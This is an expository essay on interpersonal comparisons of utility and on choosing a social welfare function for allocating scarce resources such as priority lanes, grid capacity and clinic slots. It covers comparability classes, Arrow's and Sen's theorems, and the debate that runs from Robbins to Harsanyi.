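# Interpersonal comparison of utility and urgency, and the choice of welfare function for allocating scarce resources over time

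## The allocation problem and its vocabulary

An interpersonal comparison of utility compares one person's welfare with another's. For example, we might judge that Ana is worse off than Ben, or that a free slot would do more good for her than for him. Rules for dividing a scarce resource tend to rest on such comparisons, even when their designers don't realize it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the comparisons are meaningful.

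The allocation problem is easiest to see when someone has to hand out the same scarce resource repeatedly. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) consider a highway operator who controls access to priority lanes during a morning rush of 9,000 cars. The road carries 60 cars a minute, 12 of them in the priority lanes. Everyone would like to leave at about nine, but most of them can't do so in the priority lanes. An electricity grid raises the same problem on a sunny day, when the local lines can't take all the power that the owners of solar panels could feed in, and the operator has to cut somebody's output. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case throughout *Welfarist Control Design*. They also list healthcare among the services that a society has to ration, and a clinic with more patients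 than appointments faces the same choice every morning.

Suppose drivers each give the operator a number for how urgent their trip is. The obvious policy, serving the most urgent first, assumes that every driver's number measures the same thing. Elokda and colleagues ask whether needs can be expressed "on a universal scale". If they can't, it is unclear what the operator ought to maximise.

A toll can use willingness to pay as a proxy for urgency, but willingness to pay also depends on wealth, which is why Americans have nicknamed their tolled express lanes "Lexus lanes." *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), an experimental study of a token scheme, focuses on situations where people find payment inappropriate and the allocation recurs roughly daily with no expected end. In these situations, the operator needs another way to compare people's urgency, or a rule that doesn't require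 the comparison.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility is a number attached to an outcome for a particular person, with higher numbers for outcomes the person ranks higher. The two kinds of utility differ in how much information the number carries beyond this ranking.

Ordinal utility represents only the order of a person's preferences. If a driver prefers the priority lane to the ordinary lane, and the ordinary lane to staying at home, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences correctly, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Averages of such numbers are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first gamble's 3.

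With cardinal utility, differences between the numbers are meaningful too. The usual way to measure it, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between lotteries. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and the chance of winning is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that chance is three in four, and she values a lottery at the chance-weighted average of its prizes, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok must be 4. Lotteries therefore fix cardinal utility up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u is one correct scale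 for her, every other correct scale has the form a·u + b, where a is positive.

This procedure involves only one person. A second traveller might answer every question the same way, so that his scale also puts Bangkok at 0.75. Amsterdam could still be torment to the first traveller and Cardiff a dream come true, while the second thinks of all three cities as somewhere between bad and fairly bad. Their choices would not reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, without further assumptions, neither kind of utility allows us to meaningfully compare how well off different people are or how much they gain.

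### Ranking outcomes for a group

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a society based on its members' utilities. Kenneth Arrow set up the modern framework in 1951 using only preference orderings as input, and Amartya Sen extended it in 1970 to include utility numbers. The symbols u₁, u₂, …, uₙ denote the utilities of n people at a given outcome. Three conditions on the ranking recur often.

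Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state a weak and a strong form of the Pareto principle. In the weak form, an outcome ranks higher if it gives everyone higher utility. In the strong form, it also ranks higher if some people gain and nobody loses. The principle rules out many common measures of fairness. Hall and colleagues compare a decision that costs two people 1 and 2 with another that costs them 3 each. Both people do better under the first, but the Gini index, which measures only inequality, ranks the second higher because its costs are equal.

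Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities at those two outcomes. Its force shows up when a designer tries to put people on a common footing by dividing each person's numbers by that person's own range. Hall and colleagues give a case with three possible decisions and two people, in which lower costs are better:

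| Decision | Costs to the two people | Costs after one change |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| y | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| z | 3 and 3 | 1 and 8 |

At first each person's costs span a range of 2, and x and y tie at 3 when each cost is divided by that person's range and the results are added. If only the costs of z change, as in the last column, the ranges become 3 and 6. The total for x then falls to 4/3 and the total for y to 5/3, so x wins even though the costs of x and y are the same as before. Somebody who could influence how people evaluate z could therefore determine whether x or y wins.

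Anonymity requires that only the pattern of utilities matters, not whose they are, so (7, 2) and (2, 7) are equally good. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls this symmetry and treats it as the basic requirement of fairness. Hall and colleagues, however, leave it optional, and Elokda and colleagues allow unequal weights, for instance to let emergency carers into the fast lane ahead of other drivers.

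### Adding, levelling and multiplying

Most of the argument about allocation concerns three social welfare functions. The first is the utilitarian sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

A gain of 5 to one person outweighs a loss of 4 to another, whoever the two are and however well off they were to begin with.

Leximin starts from the other end, with the worst-off person. Rearrange the utilities at each outcome from lowest to highest and write them u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎. Then outcome u ranks above outcome v if, at the first position k where the two rearranged lists differ,

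u₍ₖ₎ > v₍ₖ₎

Maximin is a cruder version of leximin that compares only the lowest utility, min(u₁, …, uₙ). Moulin illustrates the difference with a lifeboat example, in which the choice is between saving two people out of five and saving three. A place in the boat has utility 10 and a place in the water has utility 1, so the profiles are (1, 1, 1, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 10, 10, 10). Maximin ranks them equally, since somebody is in the water either way. Leximin ranks saving three higher because the third-lowest utility is 10 rather than 1.

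The Nash product multiplies gains instead of adding them, and it needs a benchmark, a fixed outcome from which to measure the gains. With b₁, …, bₙ for people's utilities at the benchmark,

W = (u₁ − b₁) × (u₂ − b₂) × … × (uₙ − bₙ)

When welfare is the product of people's gains over a benchmark, doubling one person's gain exactly makes up for halving another's. The formula requires that nobody fall below the benchmark, so designers choose a benchmark such as no service at all. For the highway, Elokda and colleagues suggest the road without priority lanes. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is how engineers usually write it.

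A made-up case with two people and three options shows how far apart the functions can be. Let the benchmark be zero for both.

| Option | Gains | Sum | Lowest gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| R | 3 and 7 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

P has the highest sum, Q is best under leximin, and R has the highest product. But the unit of a person's cardinal utility can be chosen freely. If we express the first person's gains in a unit one tenth the size, her numbers become 10, 40 and 30, though her preferences are unchanged. Q now has the highest sum, at 44, and P is best under leximin, with 10 for each person. R still has the highest product, at 210. Whether this favours the Nash product depends on whether the original units were comparable between the two people. If they were, the change of unit discarded information the operator needed. Which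 changes of scale should leave a function's ranking unchanged depends on what can be compared between people, and the different assumptions about this are formally called comparability classes.

The same three functions appear in the solar case, where Hall and colleagues set out three rules for cutting output: minimise the total energy lost, minimise the largest single cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power each owner may still feed in. If a unit of lost output harms every owner equally, the first rule is the utilitarian sum and the second is maximin. The third is the Nash product, with a complete cut-off as its benchmark. An engineer who picks one of these rules because it is customary is also choosing a social welfare function.

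Moulin's best-known illustration involves sharing over time. Colleagues in one room have to divide a radio's hours among five stations, and each of them likes exactly one station. Suppose four of ten colleagues like the first station, three like the second, and one likes each of the other three. The utilitarian sum gives the first station the whole day. Leximin gives every station a fifth. The Nash product gives each station time in proportion to its fans, so 40 per cent, 30 per cent and 10 per cent for each of the rest. Moulin finds the proportional answer appealing for music. If the stations instead carry news from five home towns to people far from home, equal shares look right to him. If the five stations are five sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to go to the fullest. Other readers may not share these intuitions, but they change from case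 to case even though only the meaning of the numbers differs.

### Two types of user and a quarter of the slots

In the radio example each person's tastes are fixed, but urgency changes over time. A small example shows what this adds. A priority lane has a large, fixed population of users, half of them type A and half type B.

| | Share of users | Urgency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | one half | 2 every day | 2 |
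| Type B | one half | 3 on half of days, 1 on the rest | 2 |

Each day the operator can serve a quarter of all users. Relative to never getting in, a user who gets in gains an amount equal to their urgency that day, and a user who doesn't gains nothing. Type B users' rushed days are independent across users and from one day to the next, so on a typical day about half of all users have urgency 2, a quarter have 3 and a quarter have 1. For now, we assume the operator can see each user's urgency without relying on users' reports.

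Each user cares about their long-run gain, meaning their average reward per day over the benchmark. If the operator chose users uniformly at random, each would get in on a quarter of days and have a long-run gain of 0.5, whatever their type. Random selection misses possible gains, because a type B user would trade a slot on a quiet day for one on a rushed day.

The numbers have a definite meaning for a single user. A type B user values a certain slot on a quiet day exactly as much as a one-in-three chance of a slot on a rushed day. No such gamble connects type B's 3 with type A's 2. Setting both averages at 2 may be even-handed, but a type A user would make all the same choices if the operator wrote down 20 instead. An operator who serves users at 3 before users at 2 therefore relies on a comparison that neither user's choices can supply. Applied to the long-run gains as written, the utilitarian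 sum, leximin and the Nash product each divide the slots differently between the two types.

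## Kinds of comparison and the rules each permits

Recording 20 instead of 2 for type A users is a mistake only if the original 2 could be meaningfully compared with type B's 3. Social choice theorists use a test from measurement theory to decide which comparisons between numbers are meaningful. The result largely determines which social welfare functions the operator can use.

### Testing statements by changing the numbers

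The model case is temperature. Suppose a town has these readings:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 59 | 77 |

Wednesday is the hottest day on both scales, and the second rise is twice the first (10 degrees against 5 in Celsius, 18 against 9 in Fahrenheit). Wednesday's temperature is 2.5 times Monday's in Celsius, but only about 1.5 times Monday's in Fahrenheit. So the order of the days and the ratio of the rises are facts about the weather, while the ratio of the temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero.

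In general, a statement about utilities is meaningful if it stays true under every change of numbers that preserves the information we assume the numbers carry. A comparability class is the set of those changes. Write φ for one of them, with φ₁ acting on the first person's numbers, φ₂ on the second's and so on. A social welfare function W passes the test for a class if, for every φ in the class and any two lists of utilities u and v,

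W(u) ≥ W(v) exactly when W(φ(u)) ≥ W(φ(v))

The more changes a class contains, the fewer statements survive and the harder it is for a rule to pass.

Each class combines an assumption about measurability within a person with one about comparability between people, and *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) separates the two. Suppose two towns each have a thermometer whose markings nobody outside the town can interpret. People in either town can tell whether today's rise was larger than yesterday's, but nobody can tell which town is warmer or which warmed up more. Better thermometers in each town would not show whether the two have the same spacing between degrees. If we learned that they did, we could compare the rises, but still not the temperatures.

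### Five classes and a special case

Suppose Ana and Ben have the following utilities, depending on how much of their trip they spend in the priority lane:

| | None of the trip | Half the trip | The whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Each row below lists the changes that one class permits, a statement that stays true under all of them, and one that doesn't. The multipliers a and aᵢ are positive.

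| Class | Permitted change | Survives | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | φᵢ(uᵢ), any increasing function for each person | Ana prefers the whole trip to half | The second half adds more for Ana than the first |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | The second half adds twice as much for Ana as the first | Ana gains more from the whole trip than Ben does |
| Level comparability | φ(uᵢ), one increasing function for everybody | Without the lane, Ana is worse off than Ben | Ana gains more from the whole trip than Ben does |
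| Unit comparability | auᵢ + bᵢ | Ana gains more from the whole trip than Ben does | Without the lane, Ana is worse off than Ben |
| Full comparability | auᵢ + b | Ana's gain from the whole trip exceeds her shortfall from Ben without it | Without the lane, Ben is twice as well off as Ana |

A statement fails if even one permitted change to the numbers makes it false. Under ordinal non-comparability we may replace Ana's 5 with 3.5, and then the second half of the trip adds only 0.5 for her while the first still adds 1. Cardinal non-comparability rules out that change but lets us halve all of Ana's numbers, which cuts her gain from 3 to 1.5, below Ben's 2. Under level comparability we may cube everyone's numbers. Ana's gain becomes 125 − 8 = 117 and Ben's becomes 216 − 64 = 152, though the order of the numbers stays the same. Unit comparability lets us add 10 to Ana's numbers alone, so we can't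 say who is worse off. Even full comparability lets us add 2 to everyone's numbers, which turns Ben's 4 against Ana's 2 into 6 against 4, so we can't say that Ben is twice as well off as Ana.

Level comparability and unit comparability are different kinds of information, and neither includes the other. Level comparability alone adds a good deal of information to people's separate rankings. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, count the patterns that an observer can tell apart when there are no ties. With two people and three outcomes, there are 36 ways to combine two separate rankings, but 720 ways to rank all six positions on one list.

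Unit comparability requires knowing the relative sizes of gains and losses, not just their order. Suppose a change benefits Ana and harms Ben and Cara, and we know only that Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss, which is larger than Cara's. The losses outweigh the gain if the numbers are 5, 4 and 3, but not if they are 10, 4 and 3, so we can't tell from this ranking which outcome has the higher sum of utilities. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, proves that if a planner may use only this ranking, and only for the two outcomes in question, the only kind of non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the usual conditions adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everybody else. The formula auᵢ + bᵢ avoids this result because it takes the relative sizes of gains as known. When there are many outcomes, a planner can work out those sizes from comparisons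 involving other outcomes.

The special case is a ratio scale with a personal unit, where each person's zero is fixed and the only permitted change is to multiply a person's numbers by a positive constant, giving aᵢuᵢ. The urgency numbers in the two-type example have this form if we take never getting in as everyone's zero and assume nothing about the units. We can then compare a type B user's 3 with the same user's 1, but not with a type A user's 2. We can still compare proportions between people, so it makes sense to say that one person's gain doubled while another's halved. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the fixed zero is itself common information. It might be the worst outcome each person could face, and it needn't be the same outcome for everybody.

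A planner can choose a class for practical or policy reasons, without taking a philosophical position. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda et al., 2025) lists several practical reasons for limiting comparisons: a farm's yield may be too hard to predict, the value of travel time is subjective, and customers can misreport their electricity needs. A limit can also reflect a deliberate policy, such as one on whether a traffic system should favour vehicles that have already been delayed. Roberts stresses the difference between meaningless comparisons and those for which we merely lack information, because a planner can try to estimate missing information.

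### How utilities become the only input

Three conditions together prevent the operator from taking other facts into account, such as that Ana has waited all week. First, unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of utilities. Second, the rule must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Third, Pareto indifference requires the rule to rank two outcomes as equally good if each person has the same utility in both. According to the welfarism theorem, when there are at least three outcomes, a rule that satisfies these conditions amounts to a single ranking of lists of utilities.

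D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this by substituting one outcome for another. Suppose society prefers x to y when x gives two people utilities of (5, 4) and y gives them (2, 6). Now take a case where x and y give the same utilities as before and a third outcome, r, also gives (5, 4).

1. By independence, society still prefers x to y, because nothing has changed at either of them.
2. By Pareto indifference, r is exactly as good as x, so society prefers r to y.
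3. By independence again, society prefers r to y whenever their utilities are (5, 4) and (2, 6), whatever happens at x.

Replacing y in the same way shows that any outcome with utilities (5, 4) ranks above any outcome with utilities (2, 6). The ranking no longer depends on any other feature of the outcomes, so Ana's week of waiting counts only if it affects her utility.

Of the three conditions, Pareto indifference most directly excludes other values. Blackorby and Bossert defend it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that one outcome should count as better for society than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise society risks making changes that benefit nobody and may harm some people.

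John Rawls objected that people are responsible for their own preferences. In his view, society should look at how it distributes "primary goods", such as basic liberties and other things any rational person would want, rather than at how satisfied people are. A rule based on satisfaction would let a driver who has cultivated a horror of queues in ahead of someone who has learned to put up with waiting, and it isn't obvious that a fair operator should do so. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that we can keep the formal theory and change what the numbers measure. They could be an index of primary goods, or of what Sen calls capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. The theorems would still hold, but we could no longer obtain the numbers from people's choices between lotteries, so we would need another way to establish their scale.

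Kevin Roberts proved a variant of the welfarism theorem in 1980 that uses the weak Pareto principle and a continuity condition in place of Pareto indifference. In his version, higher welfare makes one outcome socially better than another, but other facts may break ties. *Roberts’ Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem and repairs it with a slightly stronger continuity condition. The five classes in the table above all meet the new condition automatically, so the correction doesn't affect them.

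### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

In Sen's framework, Arrow's restriction to preference orderings becomes an invariance condition. In Baccelli's statement of Arrow's impossibility theorem, if there are two or more people and at least three outcomes, any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, the weak Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives and invariance under ordinal non-comparability has a dictator, someone whose own ranking society always follows.

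Majority voting violates unrestricted domain because it doesn't produce a consistent ranking for every set of individual preferences. If three people rank three outcomes as xyz, yzx and zxy, a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x.

A two-person example shows why a dictator appears once utilities are the only input. Compare the utilities (3, 1) with (2, 2), so that Ana does better at the first and Ben at the second. Ordinal non-comparability lets us stretch Ana's scale above 2 and Ben's scale below 2 as we like. This can turn (3, 1) into any other pair in which Ana has more than 2 and Ben less, while leaving (2, 2) unchanged. All of those pairs must therefore compare with (2, 2) in the same way. They can't all be as good as (2, 2), because some of them are better for both people than others. So either Ana wins every such conflict or Ben does, regardless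 of the sizes of the gain and loss. Shifting the two scales extends the result to every other starting point and to conflicts in which Ben gains and Ana loses, so whoever wins one conflict wins them all. Anonymity rules out even this, since it would require Ben to win whenever Ana would have won with their positions reversed.

Sen proved in 1970 that moving from ordinal to cardinal utility doesn't by itself solve this problem. The problem remains even if we can say that Ana's gain is large by her own standards and Ben's loss is small by his.

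The key step is that two points determine a straight line. Take a person with utilities p at outcome x and q at outcome y, and let φ be any increasing function. We want a positive a and some b for which

a·p + b = φ(p) and a·q + b = φ(q)

If p and q differ, the solution is

a = (φ(q) − φ(p)) / (q − p), b = φ(p) − a·p

and a is positive because φ preserves order. If p and q are equal, a = 1 and b = φ(p) − p will do. For example, cubing Ana's numbers turns her 2 and 5 into 8 and 125. Multiplying by 39 and subtracting 70 does exactly the same to those two numbers.

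Suppose a rule satisfies independence and is invariant under cardinal non-comparability. If we transform each person's utilities by an increasing function, which may differ between people, the new utilities at any two options x and y match those given by some transformation aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ with aᵢ > 0. That transformation leaves the social ranking of x and y unchanged, and by independence the ranking depends only on utilities at x and y. The rule is therefore also invariant under ordinal non-comparability, so Arrow's theorem applies.

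Only a third outcome can distinguish the two kinds of change. Ana's utility for half the trip is 3, which becomes 27 if we cube it but 47 if we multiply by 39 and subtract 70. Cardinal information involves at least three outcomes, but independence lets the rule use only two when ranking a pair.

Relaxing independence is therefore another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The Borda rule, for example, gives each person's worst outcome 0 points, the next worst 1 point and so on, and then adds up the points. It uses only people's orderings and has no dictator. Baccelli reports that most social choice theorists now see making interpersonal comparisons and relaxing independence as two alternatives, neither more fundamental than the other. He argues that they are closer than this suggests, because relaxing independence allows comparisons between people that the condition had excluded. For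 example, when the Borda rule lets one person's two-place gain outweigh another's one-place loss, it in effect compares the two.

Fixing each person's zero is a third possibility, but it works only if utilities never change sign. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found that when each person's utility has its own unit and all utilities are positive, the continuous rules that satisfy the weak Pareto principle rank outcomes by the product of people's utilities, each raised to some power. If utilities can also be negative, the same conditions again leave only a dictatorship. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a shorter proof that starts much like the two-person argument above. Rescaling can turn (1, −1,000) into (1,000, −1), so both must be better than (0, 0) or both must be worse. The size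 of the gain and the loss therefore can't matter, and the person whose sign decides the comparison is the dictator. This is harmless for the priority lane as long as zero means never getting in, since no user can do worse than that. It would matter if zero were the status quo and some users stood to lose by a change.

### From class to rule

The table below gives the main results, which go back to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) and Roberts (1980). Shilov et al. and Hall et al. restate them for engineers. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the rules must satisfy unrestricted domain, the weak Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity (tiny changes in utility can't abruptly reverse a strict ranking).

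| Class | Permitted rule | With further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | Dictatorship | Nothing, if we add anonymity |
| Cardinal non-comparability | Dictatorship | Weighted Nash product, if the rule may always consult one fixed benchmark |
| Ratio scale with a personal unit | Weighted product if all utilities are positive, dictatorship if they can have either sign | Unweighted product, if we add anonymity and utilities are positive |
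| Level comparability, with anonymity | The utility of whoever is in a chosen position, such as the worst-off or the median | Maximin, if we add a mild equity condition |
| Unit comparability | Weighted sum of utilities | Utilitarian sum, if we add anonymity |
| Full comparability | Average utility adjusted for inequality, in a way that scales with the gaps between people | The utilitarian sum, maximin and mixtures of them are all available under anonymity |

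Level comparability alone doesn't imply maximin. As Hall and colleagues note, it also permits a rule based only on the best-off person's welfare, and excluding that rule requires an equity condition. Leximin isn't in the table because it violates continuity. Blackorby and Bossert give separate conditions that single out leximin for three or more people under level comparability. These include the strong Pareto principle and the requirement that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

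The Nash product is possible under cardinal non-comparability because it uses a benchmark, the third outcome that Sen's proof excluded. The ratio of a person's gain over the benchmark at x to the same person's gain at y is the same whatever zero and unit we use for that person. The ranking of x and y still doesn't depend on any outcome other than x, y and the benchmark.

Shilov and colleagues give an example in which 40 long-distance commuters have already been delayed on one stretch of road when they join 40 short-distance commuters on the next. The shared stretch has a fast link and a slow one. If the operator can compare only additional minutes of delay, it doesn't matter who gets the fast link, because the total is the same either way. If the operator can also compare total delays, it may be right to compensate the long-distance commuters for their earlier delay. If neither comparison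 is possible, the operator can judge allocations by the product of everyone's savings relative to uncontrolled traffic.

We can also read the table from right to left, judging an invariance condition by the rules it permits. D'Aspremont and Gevers do this because they think our intuitions about justice hardly help us to judge such a condition directly. We may then reject ordinal non-comparability because it is incompatible with anonymity. Likewise, someone who is confident that a rule should add up utilities would have to find a basis for comparing gains. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) is an attempt to provide one. It restricts attention to utilities that are comparable in its own sense, uses that notion to justify unit comparability, and derives a utilitarian rule from Arrow's other conditions.

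The same test applies to the welfare number that a rule produces. Without the lane, Ana and Ben have a total utility of 6, and if Ana gets the whole trip it rises to 9. The operator can't meaningfully call this a 50 per cent improvement, because unit comparability allows us to add 10 to Ana's numbers, and then the total goes from 16 to 19, an improvement of about 19 per cent. The operator can say that letting Ana in adds one and a half times as much as letting Ben in. Shilov and colleagues show that for sums only such ratios of differences are meaningful, whereas for the Nash product ordinary ratios are. In the earlier example with three options, R's product exceeded Q's by the same proportion before and after the change of unit, 21 to 16 and then 210 to 160. For maximin under level comparability, only the order of the welfare numbers is meaningful.

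### What full comparability leaves out

In his 2006 paper, Roberts argues that even full comparability is quite restrictive. A rule must rank options the same way if we add the same constant to everybody's utility, so it can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. The ranking must also stay the same if we stretch or shrink all the differences in the same proportion, so a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

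In his example, a planner judges the utilities (8, 14) for two people to be exactly as good as (10, 10), so a gain of 4 for the second person makes up for a loss of 2 for the first. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (9, 12). Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 also leaves (10, 10) unchanged, but turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). The planner must therefore be indifferent between all four pairs. Many people would accept the first person's small sacrifice but object as the gap widened, and no rule in the last row of the table can express that view. This is a problem for people with intermediate views, but not for utilitarians, who give inequality of utility no weight at any scale, or followers of maximin, who always give it the greatest possible weight.

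Giving up the Pareto principle and letting facts other than utilities affect the ranking also helps little. Suppose a planner weights Ana's utility at 0.6 and Ben's at 0.4 in outcomes that respect some right, and reverses the weights in outcomes that violate it. If both people have a utility of 10 everywhere, the two kinds of outcome tie. Adding 100 to Ana's utility everywhere gives 70 for the outcomes that respect the right and 50 for the others, while adding 100 to Ben's does the opposite. Under unit comparability neither addition should change the ranking, so the weights must be the same everywhere and can't depend on the right. Under full comparability the weights may vary, but Roberts shows that facts other than utilities can then affect only how the rule trades one person's utility against another's, so the planner still can't treat respect for the right as worth a certain amount of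 everyone's utility.

To do better, a planner needs what Roberts calls an independent yardstick, a level of utility with a meaning of its own. Nebel, however, notes that he and others doubt whether limits on measurement imply the matching invariance conditions. A thermostat that switches on below 15 degrees Celsius depends on a particular number, but the setting is still meaningful, and we reset it to 59 when we change to Fahrenheit. A welfare function could likewise give extra weight to people below a poverty line, provided that we moved the line whenever we changed the scale. We would still have to know where the line falls on each person's scale, which is itself a comparison between people.

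## Whether comparisons between persons state facts

In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no scientific test could establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which starts from the claim that a person values an extra pound less as their income rises. Its supporters inferred that a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins thought economists had no right to draw this inference, because a claim about one person at different incomes doesn't establish how two people compare.

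### Robbins and Arrow

According to Robbins, if we disagree about whether Ana prefers one good to another at certain prices, we can ask her, or offer her both and watch what she does. He argues that nothing similar would settle whether Ana gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than Ben does from £2,000. If we ask them, each may claim to get more from an extra pound than the other. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither of them can discover by introspection what is going on in the other's mind. Robbins concludes that such comparisons rest on convention and are "essentially normative", so they have no place in pure science.

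Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation assuring us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might find this hateful, but we couldn't prove him wrong. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. Robbins accepted this assumption as convenient, but he felt "unutterable fury" at being told as a matter of fact that his neighbour was as capable of satisfaction as he was.

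Robbins didn't want governments to stop comparing people's utility. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that the practical implications of the dispute were very slender, and he described his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism. Mises Wire points out that he never called the comparisons meaningless, although people often attribute that view to him.

According to *Values in Economic Science*, Andrea Scarantino's study of Robbins and his critics, eliminating interpersonal comparisons was one of the central innovations of the "New Welfare Economics" of the late 1930s. This school counted a policy as a potential improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually paid. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that this test implicitly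 relies on interpersonal comparisons, because it in effect assumes that an extra dollar benefits everyone equally, however rich they are.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow took a stronger position than Robbins. He held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", and that measuring one person's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons either. Baccelli notes that Arrow restated his impossibility theorem as a result about what happens if we exclude interpersonal comparisons, though whether social choice needs them is a separate question. Arrow later revised his view of these comparisons and adopted the approach through imagined preferences described below.

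### What the premises prove

An argument that ruled out all knowledge of other people's minds would prove too much, so we should check how far each step goes.

Even the first premise depends on things nobody can observe. Greaves and Lederman describe Ahmed, who wants to catch a seven o'clock train. He leaves home at six because he wrongly believes he has to. He would have liked to stay longer, and leaving at half past six would have been early enough. To learn from his choice what he cares about, we have to know what he believes. If we ask him instead, we have to trust that what he says matches his state of mind. Anyone who accepts these inferences about what people want needs a reason to reject similar inferences about how strongly they want it.

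Robbins's remark about blood also applies to a patient with a broken leg. We can examine the leg and hear the groans, but neither is the pain itself. If this meant we couldn't compare two people's satisfactions, it would also mean we couldn't know whether anybody else had any.

The economist William Stanley Jevons had already given a narrower argument that avoids this problem. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes his suggestion that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another. Jevons thought we would never discover the difference if it were the same in every direction, just as the operator can't tell from type A users' choices whether to write 2 or 20. His argument allows that other people have feelings, and even that we know the relative sizes of each person's own feelings. But it depends on choices being our only evidence, and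 someone whose feelings were a thousand times as strong might also groan louder.

The second premise also causes trouble for comparisons within a single life. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, observes that people judge that they enjoy playing the piano more now than they did as teenagers, and save money because they expect it to do them more good later. Pivato regards these as comparisons between different people, because a person's psychology can change so much over the years. A follower of Robbins can reply that Ana remembers her own past and doesn't remember Ben's. This defends her judgement about the piano better than her decision to save, because she has no memory of being older.

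The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises anyway. Some definite number of people sneezed in Rome on the day Julius Caesar died, though nobody will ever find out how many. Similarly, the lack of a test might leave us ignorant about whose satisfaction is greater without making it a question about values. To infer that comparisons are meaningless because they can't be tested, Arrow needs the further principle that a statement has factual content only if somebody could test it, which few philosophers now accept in that form. Robbins offers some independent evidence that the comparisons rest on convention, since different societies make different assumptions about how much satisfaction different people are capable of. But societies have disagreed just as widely about the age of the earth, which is a matter of fact.

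### Evidence from behaviour and circumstances

I. M. D. Little, in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), held that comparisons of happiness are normally empirical judgements. We judge from people's behaviour and circumstances that one is happier than another, much as we might judge that one is angrier. On this view, an operator who sees one driver taking an injured child to hospital and another going to buy curtains has good evidence about who would gain more from the priority lane.

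Greaves and Lederman also treat the clearest cases as data. In a companion paper, they write that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference between the two was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. The first claim compares levels of well-being and the second compares differences. They think it counts against a theory of well-being if it can't make sense of these claims.

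The operator can't get a scale for unclear cases from the clear ones, because circumstances have many dimensions, such as health, wealth and freedom, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. As Pivato reports, Arrow pointed out in 1973 that weighting the dimensions replaces one difficulty with an equally hard one, since it isn't obvious why the same weights should apply to two people with very different aims in life. Assuming that people express the same feelings in the same way makes behaviour easier to interpret, but some people complain much more readily than others.

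The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption in 1955 as sound scientific method. If two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, he argued, we have no reason to postulate a hidden difference between them. The sceptic answers, in the philosopher Donald Davidson's words, that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

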